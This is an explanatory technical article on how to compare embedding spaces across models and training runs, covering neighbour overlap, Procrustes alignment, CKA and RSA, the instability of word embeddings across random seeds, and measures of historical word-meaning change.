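# Comparing embedding spaces across models and training runs

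## How two embedding spaces can be compared

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an object, such as a word, image, sentence, document or node in a graph. The numbers are coordinates that give the object a position, and training tends to put objects with similar uses or appearances close together. A search engine can therefore look for documents near a query, and a linguist can look for the words near *broadcast* in books from the 1900s. The positions a model gives to a set of objects make up its embedding space.

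The same objects can have many embedding spaces. A company might replace its embedding model with a newer one. A researcher might train a model twice, from different random starting weights or on text from two different decades, or edit the finished vectors to remove a stereotype. A per-object score measures how much one object, such as a word or image, has changed position between two spaces, and a global score summarizes the overall change in a single number.

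An example with five words in two dimensions shows how these scores work. Real spaces have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. In space A, *river*, *lake* and *bank* are on one side, and *money* and *loan* are on the other. Space B is made from A by moving *bank* to (0.4, 0.9), near the money words, and then rotating the whole space 90 degrees anticlockwise.

| Word | Vector in A | Vector in B | Cosine of the two vectors | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Neighbour overlap |
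|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | lake, bank | lake, bank | 1 |
| lake | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.9) | 0 | bank, river | river, bank | 1 |
| bank | (0.9, 0.4) | (−0.9, 0.4) | −0.67 | lake, river | loan, money | 0 |
| money | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | loan, bank | loan, bank | 1 |
| loan | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0 | money, bank | bank, money | 1 |

### Why the axes have no common meaning

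Inside one space, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. In space A, the cosine is 0.98 for *river* and *lake* and 0.22 for *river* and *loan*.

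The same formula can mislead when applied across spaces, for example to *river* in A and *river* in B. It gives 0 for *river*, *lake*, *money* and *loan*, although these four words have kept all their relations to one another. *River* in B even occupies the same point as *money* in A. *Bank*, the only word that really moved, gets a different value, −0.67, but that value depends on which way the space turned. Had it turned clockwise instead, *bank* would have scored +0.67 and looked like the most stable of the five words.

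Embedding spaces can differ by a rotation because many training procedures score a model only on the relations between its vectors, which a rotation doesn't change. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal et al., 2026) explains this for models such as CLIP, which learn to give an image and its caption a high dot product and mismatched pairs a low one. Applying the same rotation to all the image and text vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, so the training loss stays the same too. The orientation a model ends up with therefore depends on accidents such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

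In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, to compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers each. When plotted, the compressed images formed nearly the same arrangement in every run, but in a different orientation. The researchers also took about 20,000 English words that have vectors in both word2vec and fastText, two widely used sets of word embeddings trained on different data. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its cosines to 300 fixed reference words, the average rose to 0.86. The two embedding spaces therefore shared much of their structure, and comparing the vectors directly had missed nearly all of this similarity.

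If the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the direct cosine between them is undefined. A comparison can usually treat a rotation of the space as harmless, but not when the axes have fixed meanings. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison measures, mentions word embeddings with such axes, for example a scale from "bright" to "dark".

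### Comparing neighbours

One way around the problem is never to compare vectors across spaces at all. Take an object, list its k nearest neighbours in the first space and its k nearest neighbours in the second, and count the names that appear on both lists. With s shared names, two versions of the score are in common use:

neighbour overlap = s / k

Jaccard similarity = s / (2k − s)

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. With k = 10 and 6 shared neighbours, overlap is 0.6 and Jaccard is 6/14, or 0.43. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and rank objects in the same order, but Jaccard is lower when the lists partly overlap. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), which describes a visual tool for inspecting pairs of spaces, uses Jaccard similarity to score every object. Averaging either score over all objects gives a global score.

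In the five-word example, with k = 2, *bank* scores 0 and every other word scores 1, as they should. The turn doesn't affect the score because it preserves the angles within each space. The score works just as well when the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

It also ignores how close the neighbours are. *Money* has *bank* on its list in both spaces, so it scores 1, yet the cosine between the two words is 0.41 in A and 0.91 in B. In A, *bank* made the list only because no other word was nearer. A less coarse measure, second-order cosine similarity, pools the neighbours from both lists, computes the object's cosine to each of them in A and again in B, and takes the cosine between the two resulting vectors. *Bank* scores 0.82 on this measure instead of 0. Which measure is better depends on the use. Someone running a search system cares about the list, since that is what the user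 sees.

The overlap between two models' nearest-neighbour lists also depends on the pool of candidates searched. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, ran ten text embedding models over the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers. When the search covered only papers from the same discipline and five-year period, two models shared on average 30.3% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours, or about eight papers. When it covered 400,000 papers from all disciplines and periods, the same models shared 17.5%. An overlap figure is hard to interpret without its k, its pool of candidates and a chance baseline, which is the score that two unrelated spaces would get.

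### Turning one space to fit the other

Another approach undoes the rotation and then compares vectors directly. Write the vectors of space A as the rows of a matrix X and those of space B as the rows of Y, with the same object in the same row. Procrustes alignment looks for the matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition restricts Q to rotations and reflections, so it cannot alter any distance or angle inside X. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The exact solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. The distance that remains after alignment is a global score, and the cosine between an object's aligned vector and its vector in the other space gives a score for each object. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic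 Change*, used this cosine to measure how far individual words had moved between periods.

On the five words, the best rotation from A to B is about 98 degrees, not 90. The method minimises the total squared error, so it turns a little too far to bring *bank* closer to its new position. After alignment the four unmoved words have cosine 0.99 and *bank* has 0.83. The ranking is right, but the unmoved words appear to have changed slightly. Fitting Q on those four alone would give each of them a cosine of exactly 1 and *bank* 0.74. The choice of objects for the fit therefore matters, and it matters more when a large share of them has changed.

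Alignment needs paired objects and, in its basic form, equal dimensions. It also assumes that a rotation accounts for most of the difference between the spaces, which may be false. The assumption holds well for some families of models. Gupta and colleagues found that a single orthogonal map, plus a shift of the mean, approximately maps the space of one CLIP-type model onto that of another trained on different data. They fitted the map using only images, and it also aligned the text vectors.

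The method extends to more than two models. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, pad shorter vectors with zeros, rotate each model's space towards the average of all the spaces, recompute the average and repeat until it stops changing. A new image's score is then the average cosine among its aligned vectors. To test the alignment, they took an image's vector from one model and looked for the nearest vector in another, among 5,000 images not used in the fit. For every supervised vision model they tried, the nearest vector belonged to the same image at least 64% of the time, against 0.02% by chance. Once the rotations are fixed, an object's score does not depend on which other objects are in the test set, whereas its neighbour overlap does.

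### Comparing all the pairwise similarities

The remaining approach also looks only within each space, but it uses every pair of objects instead of the nearest few. It came from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models but could not tell which unit of the model corresponded to which measured patch of brain. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008) proposed comparing the systems without matching units, by building a table for each system of how differently it responds to every pair of stimuli and then comparing the tables.

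Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not specify how to fill the tables or how to compare them. They are often compared with a rank correlation, which measures how closely the two tables agree on the order of the pairs from least to most similar. The five words form ten pairs. The six pairs without *bank* have the same cosines in A and B, while the other four swap values. For instance, the cosine for *river* and *bank* goes from 0.91 in A to 0.41 in B, and the cosine for *bank* and *money* goes from 0.41 to 0.91. The rank correlation between the two sets of ten cosines is 0.69.

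The best-known score of this type in machine learning is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. First subtract from each column of X and Y its average. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator of CKA equals the sum, over all pairs of objects i and j, of (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ), where xᵢ and yᵢ are object i's centred vectors in the two spaces. It is large when pairs that are similar in one space are also similar in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, interprets CKA as the cosine between the two centred tables of similarities, each treated as one long vector. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and X and Y may have different numbers of columns. The plain formula can give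 inflated values when there are fewer objects than dimensions, so careful studies use a corrected version.

For the five words, CKA is 0.76, the average neighbour overlap is 0.8, the RSA correlation is 0.69, and the average cosine after Procrustes alignment is 0.96. All four values correctly describe the same two spaces, but they are on different scales, so a 0.9 on one measure is not comparable to a 0.9 on another.

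### Which differences each measure ignores

Every measure treats some changes as no change at all. Klabunde and colleagues list these for more than thirty measures. For the ones discussed here, "yes" means that the score stays the same after the change:

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Scaling everything equally | Shifting everything equally | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
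| Direct cosine | no | yes | no | no |
| Neighbour overlap, with cosine | yes | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | no |
| Procrustes, then cosine | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |

RSA has no row because its behaviour depends on the similarity measure used. It ignores rotation when the measure is cosine similarity, but generally not when it is the Pearson correlation between response patterns, which was the original choice.

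The column for shifts is easy to overlook, but cosine measures angles from the origin, so moving the origin changes it. Subtracting the average vector from space A lowers the cosine between *river* and *money* from 0 to −0.98, though the words keep their positions relative to one another. The neighbour lists stay the same here, but some would change in a larger space. Before comparing figures from two studies, it helps to check whether both centred their vectors.

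The last column is disputed. Stretching the second axis of space A to three times its length replaces *river* with *loan* among the neighbours of *bank*, so its overlap with the original falls to 0.5. Yet the stretch destroys no information, and a later layer of the network could undo it by dividing the second coordinate by three. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible linear map to the hidden vectors of small trained image classifiers and its inverse to the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the average Jaccard similarity of the ten-neighbour lists before and after was 0.72. (Cain takes this to mean that about 28% of neighbours changed, but by the formula above, a Jaccard similarity of 0.72 corresponds to roughly 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so about 16% changed.) Cain advises relying on quantities that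 such maps don't change, or else choosing and stating a standard set of coordinates.

Some measures are unaffected by any invertible linear map. One is canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-correlated combinations of coordinates in the two spaces. Kornblith and colleagues argue that such measures discard too much. They prove that when a space has at least as many dimensions as there are objects, and the vectors are linearly independent, a measure of this kind returns the same score whatever the arrangement. With five words in a 300-dimensional space, for example, some linear map will carry almost any arrangement of the five onto any other. They add that training is sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to produce spaces that are long in the same directions. Training does produce random orientations, but Cain had to insert the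 stretches by hand.

That seems a good reason to ignore rotations but not stretches, as neighbour overlap and CKA do. Given Cain's result, though, a changed neighbour list shows only that the geometry changed, not that the model behaves differently. Similarity tables have the same weakness. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that when the stimuli have a symmetry, functionally equivalent representations need not be rotations of one another, and when they aren't, their tables differ.

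### What a high global score can hide

In the example, one word in five moved, and every global score reflected the change. If each of the four unmoved positions holds a hundred words instead of one, and *bank* remains a single word, CKA rises from 0.76 to 0.997, even though *bank* moves exactly as before and its neighbour overlap is still 0.

CKA can miss large changes in the positions of individual objects because its formula sums over all pairs of objects. With n objects, the sum has n² terms, and each object appears in 2n − 1 of them. For 10,000 images, that is 0.02% of the terms, so one image could end up anywhere without visibly affecting the total. Even changes to several hundred images can go unnoticed. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, a comparison for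 which CKA typically exceeds 0.9. They then scored each of 10,000 test images with PNKA, which compares an image's similarities to all the other images across the two classifiers. On average, about 710 images scored below 0.85. The researchers chose that threshold themselves, but the two classifiers also disagreed most often on the images below it.

Treny Ortega's study of scientific papers shows a related gap between global and local agreement. When each of 26 disciplines is represented by the average of 256 of its papers, the ten models agree closely about the arrangement, with an average CKA of 0.94. Yet for a typical paper, the same models share only eight of 25 neighbours. Some of the contrast comes from comparing disciplines in one case and individual papers in the other. Averaging 256 papers smooths out most of the differences between models, and CKA among the individual papers of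 a discipline is only about 0.63. Across the 45 pairs of models, those with higher CKA also tended to share more neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A global score is therefore a fair guide to which models resemble each other most, but not to whether a given paper has kept its neighbours.

### Where the differences come from

In the five-word example, the cause of every difference is known in advance. With real models it has to be worked out, and there can be several causes at once. The mildest is chance. When the same model is trained again on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, some neighbours change although nothing of substance has. This happens with both word embeddings and image classifiers. Different training text is another cause, as when one set of word vectors comes from books of the 1900s and another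 from books of the 1990s, or when two groups of people wrote the tweets. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material such as film reviews, starts from the old space and moves parts of it. An editor may also change vectors on purpose, for example to remove gender stereotypes, and then needs to know whether the intended words moved and the others stayed. The largest differences arise between models with no shared history, such as two competing text embedding models in a search system, or a vision model and a language model trained on different kinds of data. In every case but the first, the change of interest is mixed with ordinary variation between training runs or with the effects of the measure, so a score of 0.6 for a single word means little without the word's score when only the seed changes.

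## Word embeddings retrained on the same text

Retraining a model on the same text with a new random seed is the simplest comparison, because the text doesn't change. Any change in a word's neighbours is therefore noise from training.

Most measurements of this noise use embeddings from two methods of the 2010s, word2vec and GloVe. Word2vec goes through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the words a few places to either side. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the text, then fits vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithms of those counts. Both methods give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in.

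### One word in three runs

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, that two embedding spaces have in common. They trained word2vec three times, from different random starts, on a collection of articles from the Arts section of the *New York Times*. Their example is *international*, which occurs 106 times in the collection. Runs 1 and 2 shared four of the word's ten neighbours, runs 1 and 3 shared three, and runs 2 and 3 shared five, for an average of 40%. Only *metropolitan* and *national* were on all three lists. The third list also had *ballet*, *jazz* and *glimmerglass* (an opera festival), none of which was on the first. A reader who saw only the third list might conclude that the Arts pages used the word mainly for the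 performing arts.

An overlap of 40% is still far above chance. The collection has a vocabulary of 10,508 words, so two unrelated spaces would share about 0.1% of their ten-neighbour lists. The runs place *international* in the same general area, but the list of its ten closest words changes from run to run.

Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec ten times on the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text, and grouped the words by frequency. Stability was low for rare words, high for very common words, and varied widely for words in between. Many words that occurred 100 to 200 times were unstable, so a minimum-frequency cutoff doesn't guarantee reliable neighbours.

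Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, found that stability varied widely among words at every frequency. They split the vocabulary of each of four collections of 41 to 49 million words into five equally large groups by frequency. The typical overlap rose with frequency, as in the earlier study, but every group contained both stable and unstable words. Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from the grouping, because the top fifth of a vocabulary of 200,000 words includes some that occur a few hundred times and some that occur a hundred thousand times.

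Stability also depends on the embedding method. Borah and colleagues compared word2vec and GloVe with fastText, which is related to word2vec but builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling. In their test of training length, fastText's overlap between seeds was around 90%, while word2vec and GloVe stayed below 60% even after 30 passes through the text. However, fastText was the most stable of the three for only 63% of individual words.

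### Which factors predicted stability

Wendlandt and colleagues used a regression to find out why some words are more stable than others. It predicted a word's stability from properties of the word, the texts and the algorithms, and covered the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their text collections. Five of the collections were sections of the *New York Times*, one combined those five, and one held proceedings of the European Parliament. The researchers trained word2vec, GloVe and an older counting method called PPMI at five vector sizes from 50 to 800 dimensions. They used five random starts for each setting of word2vec and GloVe, but only one run for PPMI, which has no random component. Each of the regression's roughly 27.8 million data points was one word in one pair of embedding spaces.

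It accounted for 30.1% of the variance. These were the main factors:

| Factor | Weight | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| How late the word first appears in the training text (earlier and later of the two positions) | −1.52 and −1.49 | Without these, the regression accounts for 29.1% of the variance |
| Word is usually a numeral | 1.12 | Numerals average 47% stability, nouns 30% |
| Share of vocabulary the two collections have in common | 1.01 | |
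| Both spaces come from the same collection | 0.91 | Stability is much lower across collections |
| Both spaces come from the same algorithm | 0.78 | |
| Word frequency | below 0.1 in size | On its own, accounts for 0.8% of the variance |

The weights are hard to interpret because the factors have different ranges. A weight gives the change in predicted stability for one unit of the factor. For "same algorithm", one unit is the difference between no and yes, while for raw frequency it is one more occurrence out of possibly thousands. The factors also overlap, and the regression penalises large weights, so the weight is spread across related factors. Position in the text has the largest weights, yet dropping it lowers explained variance by one percentage point.

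The 30% also reflects more than random seeds, because many of the pairs differed in text, algorithm or dimension as well. Several of the strongest factors describe those differences. In the Penn Treebank runs, where only the random start varied, more frequent words tended to be more stable, so frequency's tiny share in the regression doesn't mean it is irrelevant to seed noise.

### Where the randomness enters

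A word2vec vector starts at a random point and moves mainly when its word appears in the text. A word that occurs thousands of times gets thousands of updates, which largely erase the effect of the starting point. A word that occurs six times gets few updates, and word2vec may skip some of the common words around it because it randomly drops frequent words to save time.

The order of the text affects word2vec because its training steps shrink over time, so shuffling the documents changes which uses of a word get the largest steps. GloVe and PPMI collect all their counts before fitting any vectors, so the order doesn't affect them.

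Fixing the seed does not remove all of this variation. *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (Regneri, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) studies a recommender system at the retailer OTTO that applies word2vec to shoppers' clicks, treating products as words and visits as sentences. Google's word2vec program already uses fixed random numbers, yet five models trained on the same file shared on average only 75% of a product's five nearest neighbours. The models differed because 30 parallel processes updated the same table of vectors without waiting for one another, so the updates arrived in a different order each time.

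With a single process and a few other changes, the researchers got identical models from identical data. They then retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 1.3 million visits. The overlap of the 15 nearest neighbours with the original model fell to 93.6% under one training shortcut, hierarchical softmax, and to 80.5% under another, negative sampling. Hierarchical softmax arranges the products in a tree by frequency, and removing one visit can reshuffle much of the tree. When the researchers kept the tree fixed, the overlap rose above 99%, so nearly all of the change under hierarchical softmax had come from the tree rather than from what the shopper had looked at in the missing visit.

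Making a program deterministic also has the drawback of replacing a random distortion with a fixed one, as Rettenmeier (2020) points out in *Word Embeddings*. The neighbours then look reliable because they never change, but they still depend on one arbitrary starting point.

Ambiguity is another plausible source of instability. The single vector for *bank* must lie somewhere between the river words and the money words, so a small shift could fill its list of nearest neighbors with words from either group. There is little evidence for this. Wendlandt and colleagues included the number of dictionary senses in their regression and found a weight below 0.1, but the weights are too hard to compare for this to confirm or rule out an effect.

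### Crowded neighbourhoods

A word can also lose neighbours when its vector has hardly moved. Rettenmeier trained word2vec repeatedly on the English Wikipedia and compared the nearest neighbours of *momentum*. Two runs shared eight of the top ten. One word that dropped out, *relativistic*, went from 10th place to 16th, although its cosine with *momentum* fell only from 0.572 to 0.564. Across 32 runs, the cosines between *momentum* and its closest neighbours typically varied by about 0.01, which is enough to move a word several ranks around 10th place.

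For the single nearest neighbour, the expected overlap follows from a simple formula. If word s comes first in a share pₛ of all runs, the chance that two runs agree is

expected overlap (k = 1) = Σₛ pₛ²

For *momentum*, Rettenmeier estimates the shares at 0.867 for *inertia*, 0.124 for *momenta* and 0.009 for *kinetic*. The squares of these shares add up to 0.77. If *inertia* and *momenta* had been equally close, the sum would have been 0.5 with the same noise.

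Rettenmeier then predicted the neighbour overlap of 1,000 words per language, assuming that every cosine varies by the same amount between runs. Under this assumption, the predictions can reflect only how tightly the neighbours are packed. They correlated at 0.97 or higher with the measured overlap at k = 1, for word2vec, GloVe and fastText in seven languages. Rettenmeier concludes that neighbour overlap is practically useless for measuring how far a word's vector moves between runs, and proposes comparing the word's cosines with all other words instead.

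That is a good reason not to read a low overlap as a large movement. This caveat matters less to someone who will use the neighbour list itself, since the list did change. The choice of k also needs some care. Wendlandt and colleagues found that average GloVe stability barely depends on k, but the ranking of individual words does. In Rettenmeier's runs, the rank correlation between stability at k = 2 and at k = 50 was 0.65 for word2vec, 0.42 for GloVe and 0.29 for fastText.

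### Effects on tasks built on the embeddings

Unstable neighbours would be a minor problem if programs that use the embeddings still gave the same answers. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, tested this by changing the training data slightly and keeping the seeds the same. They trained one set of embeddings on Wikipedia from 2017 and another on Wikipedia from 2018. On each set they trained classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, or that find names in text, and counted how many predictions differed between the two.

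The share ranged from a few percent to about 26%, depending on the task, the method and the size of the vectors. Size has two parts here. Dimension is the number of coordinates, and precision is the number of bits that store each one. Multiplied together, they give the memory M per word, in bits. Up to about 1,000 bits, the researchers' rule of thumb is

disagreement ≈ C − 1.3 log₂ M

in percentage points, where C is a constant for the task. Each doubling of memory lowers the disagreement by about 1.3 points. Going from 100 coordinates of one bit to 100 coordinates of eight bits is three doublings, or about four points. Doubling the precision helped slightly more than doubling the dimension, but above four bits per coordinate further precision made little difference. Coarse rounding probably hurts because a coordinate near a rounding boundary can jump to the next value after a tiny shift.

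A classifier's predictions also depend on its own random seed, so attributing every changed prediction to the embeddings would overstate their effect. On one sentiment task, changing the order of the classifier's training sentences altered 9.0% of predictions, even with the word2vec embeddings held fixed. Replacing the 2017 embeddings with the 2018 ones altered 6.6%.

Neighbour overlap turned out to be a good guide to these effects. Across vectors of different dimension and precision, spaces with lower overlap tended to produce more disagreement, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.94 over five tasks and three embedding methods. The average cosine distance after Procrustes alignment did worse, at 0.10 to 0.70. Leszczynski and colleagues also derived a measure that gives the expected disagreement exactly when the task is ordinary linear regression. If the columns of U are the left singular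 vectors of the embedding matrix X, the model's predictions for target values y are

UUᵀy

These depend only on the space that the columns of X span, so rotating or stretching the embedding doesn't change them. Stretching can change the neighbour lists, however, so the theory gives no reason to expect neighbour overlap to predict disagreement. Yet on most tasks, neighbour overlap predicted it about as well as the derived measure did.

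Training the embeddings further on a downstream task can partly offset the effects of their instability. A part-of-speech tagger that Wendlandt and colleagues built on word2vec embeddings reached 85.0% accuracy with the vectors frozen and 95.5% when training could adjust them. The vectors of the least stable words generally changed the most. Leszczynski and colleagues found that sentiment classifiers disagreed much less when they could update their embeddings.

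### More dimensions do not always help

For word embeddings, extra dimensions tend to reduce seed noise up to a point. Borah and colleagues found that, for all three methods, overlap rose until about 300 dimensions and then levelled off. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) tested whether the same pattern holds for graphs in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*. A node embedding assigns a vector to each member of a network, such as a paper in a citation network or a person in a social network.

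They tested five methods on seven real networks of 2,405 to 51,820 nodes, using eleven embedding sizes from 4 to 4,096 dimensions. They trained nearly every combination 30 times and compared all 435 pairs of runs. Including tests on artificial networks, they trained more than 150,000 embeddings.

The stability of node2vec and ASNE neighbour lists generally rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off, as it does for word embeddings. This may be because both methods, as implemented in the study, train in much the same way as word2vec. GraphSAGE, which computes a node's vector from the vectors of sampled neighbours in the network, was most stable at intermediate dimensions, and VERSE usually was too. On the artificial networks, larger graphs generally needed more dimensions before the stability of node2vec and ASNE levelled off, so a number of dimensions that is enough for one network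 may be too small for another.

The study also shows why stability alone is a poor goal. These are GraphSAGE results on a network of 2,405 linked Wikipedia pages, where a classifier had to sort the pages into 17 topics:

| Setting | Accuracy | Jaccard similarity of neighbour lists | Cosine after Procrustes alignment | Predictions that differ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 dimensions | 60.2% | 0.196 | 0.601 | 37.2% |
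| 4,096 dimensions | 20.4% | 0.185 | 0.896 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 dimensions, settings re-tuned | 16.4% | 0.444 | 0.935 | 4.2% |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.196 means that two runs share about a third of a page's neighbours. At 4,096 dimensions, the aligned cosine looks excellent, but the neighbour lists are no more stable than before. After re-tuning, only 4.2% of predictions differ between runs, but they agree because the classifier learned almost nothing and put 95 to 97% of the pages in the most common topic.

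In the study's other results, stability and accuracy conflicted less. The dimension with the most stable predictions often had nearly the best accuracy too, partly because accurate classifiers can differ on only a few predictions. Neighbour lists showed no such pattern, so measuring accuracy cannot replace a direct check of stability.

### Comparing conditions with repeated runs

Repeated runs help separate a real difference from seed noise. To test whether a word has different neighbours in text A and text B, one can train several models on each text, changing the seed and document order every time, and then compute the word's average neighbour overlap separately for all pairs of runs on A, all pairs on B, and all pairs with one run from each. Wendlandt and colleagues define stability between two sets of spaces as the last of these averages. If the word is used similarly in both texts, the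 average between texts should be about as high as the averages within each text.

This invented example has three runs on each of two texts, A and B, with k = 10. There are three pairs of runs within A, three within B and nine between A and B.

| Word | Overlap within A | Overlap within B | Overlap between A and B | Average within minus between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
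| gown | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

With a single model per text, *cell* and *gown* would both show an overlap of about 0.36 and seem to have changed equally. The repeated runs show that *cell* has stable neighbours within each text but different ones across the two. The neighbours of *gown* vary between runs even on the same text, and changing the text adds almost no further variation. The subtraction also addresses much of Rettenmeier's objection, since a crowded neighbourhood lowers the overlap within each text as well as between them.

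The number of runs limits how much the comparison can prove. The nine pairs between A and B come from only six models, so they are not nine independent measurements. A fair test regroups the models at random and measures how often the gap is as large as the real one. Six models can form two groups of three in just 10 ways, so even the clearest result has a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. Five runs per text would allow 126 ways and bring that probability below 1%. That is adequate for a single word chosen in advance, but in a search through 2,521 words, about 20 would pass by chance.

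## Word embeddings trained on books from different decades

When two embedding spaces are trained on different texts, some of the difference between them reflects how people used words, and the rest is noise. Historical linguists want to isolate the differences in word use. Much of their work builds on HistWords, a set of embeddings that Hamilton and colleagues released in 2016, with a separate space for each decade from 1800 onwards.

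Most of the text comes from Google Books, in English, French, German and Chinese. The full English collection has 850 billion words. A smaller source, the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), has 410 million words and a balanced mix of genres. For each decade, word2vec learned a 300-dimensional vector for every word that was common enough, using the four words on either side of each occurrence. Procrustes alignment then rotated each decade's space to fit the next.

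The researchers listed the ten words in English fiction that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged that seven had really changed meaning. *Wanting*, for example, went from "lacking" to "desiring". *Romance* was on the list only because some of the scanned books carried advertisements. The researchers chose fiction because scientific terms dominated the list for the full English collection, where the mix of books had changed over the century.

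### Two measures of change

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, used these embeddings to compare two ways of scoring a word's change from one decade to the next. The first, which they call the global measure, is the cosine distance between the word's two aligned vectors:

d_G(w) = 1 − cos(w_t, w_{t+1})

"Global" refers here to the word's position in the whole space. It is still a per-object score.

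The second, the local neighbourhood measure, is one minus the second-order cosine similarity, so it needs no alignment. The pool holds the word's 25 nearest neighbours from each decade, or between 25 and 50 words in all. If s_t and s_{t+1} are the lists of the word's cosines to this pool in the two decades, the change is

d_L(w) = 1 − cos(s_t, s_{t+1})

Suppose *cell* has only four pooled neighbours, two words about prisons and two about telephones. In the first decade its similarities to them are (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and in the second they are (0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7). The products of matching entries add up to 0.46, and each list has a squared length of 1.18. The cosine is therefore 0.46 / 1.18 = 0.39, and the change is 0.61.

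The local measure detects only changes in the proportions between these similarities. If all four had halved, to (0.4, 0.35, 0.1, 0.05), the cosine would be 1 and the measured change would be 0, even though *cell* would have moved away from all its neighbours. The global measure can detect that kind of movement, but it is also affected by any error in the alignment.

### Nouns, verbs and six chosen words

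Hamilton and colleagues wanted to separate two causes of change. In a cultural shift, something new in the world, such as the mobile phone, gives a word a new use. Linguistic drift is slower and follows patterns that recur in many words, as when a word for describing facts comes to express the speaker's attitude. They used part of speech as a proxy for cause instead of sorting thousands of words individually. Linguists had already argued that nouns are more prone to cultural shifts and verbs to regular drift.

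They tested the proxy on six datasets:

| Dataset | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books, all English | 5,299 | 2,722 |
| Google Books, English fiction | 4,941 | 3,128 |
| Google Books, German | 5,443 | 1,844 |
| Google Books, French | 2,310 | 4,992 |
| COHA, words as printed | 4,077 | 1,267 |
| COHA, dictionary forms | 3,389 | 783 |

For each dataset they ran one regression per measure, on the changes between all consecutive decades. In outline, the model was

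change = a · frequency + b_decade + c · noun + z_word + error

where "noun" is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. The term b_decade allows for decades in which the whole vocabulary moved more than usual. The random effect z_word makes this a mixed model, and allows for the fact that repeated measurements of one word resemble one another. The coefficient c then gives the difference between nouns and verbs of equal frequency in the same decade.

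In all six datasets, c was higher for the local measure than for the global one. Nouns changed far more than verbs by the local measure, while verbs tended to change more by the global one. French nouns had high rates of change overall. The pattern held when the researchers grouped adjectives and adverbs with verbs, and they report consistent results for neighbourhoods of 10 to 50 words. However, the six datasets overlap, since COHA appears twice and the full English collection also covers fiction.

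The researchers then took six words with well-documented histories and measured their change in the English Google Books data between the 1850s and the 1990s:

| Word | Older use | Newer use | Measure that showed more change |
|---|---|---|---|
| actually | stating a fact: food someone had actually eaten | giving an opinion: "I actually agree" | global |
| must | obligation: we must have faith | inference: you must have heard | global |
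| promise | giving one's word | seeming likely: the day promised to be lovely | global |
| gay | cheerful | homosexual | local |
| virus | an infection | a harmful computer program | local |
| cell | a room in a prison | a mobile phone | local |

All six words fell on the predicted side. The probability of this would be 1 in 64 if each word were equally likely to fall on either side. But the researchers picked the words as clear examples of each type, so the result is weak evidence of how the measures would sort an ordinary vocabulary.

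Part of speech is also a loose proxy for the kind of change. The verb *broadcast* went from scattering seed to transmitting by radio, which is a cultural shift, and Hamilton and colleagues used it as a test word in their earlier paper. Nouns also drift in regular ways. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *board*, which went from a table to the people sitting around it and then to a governing body. Even *gay* fits awkwardly, because it is an adjective and the wider regression grouped adjectives with verbs.

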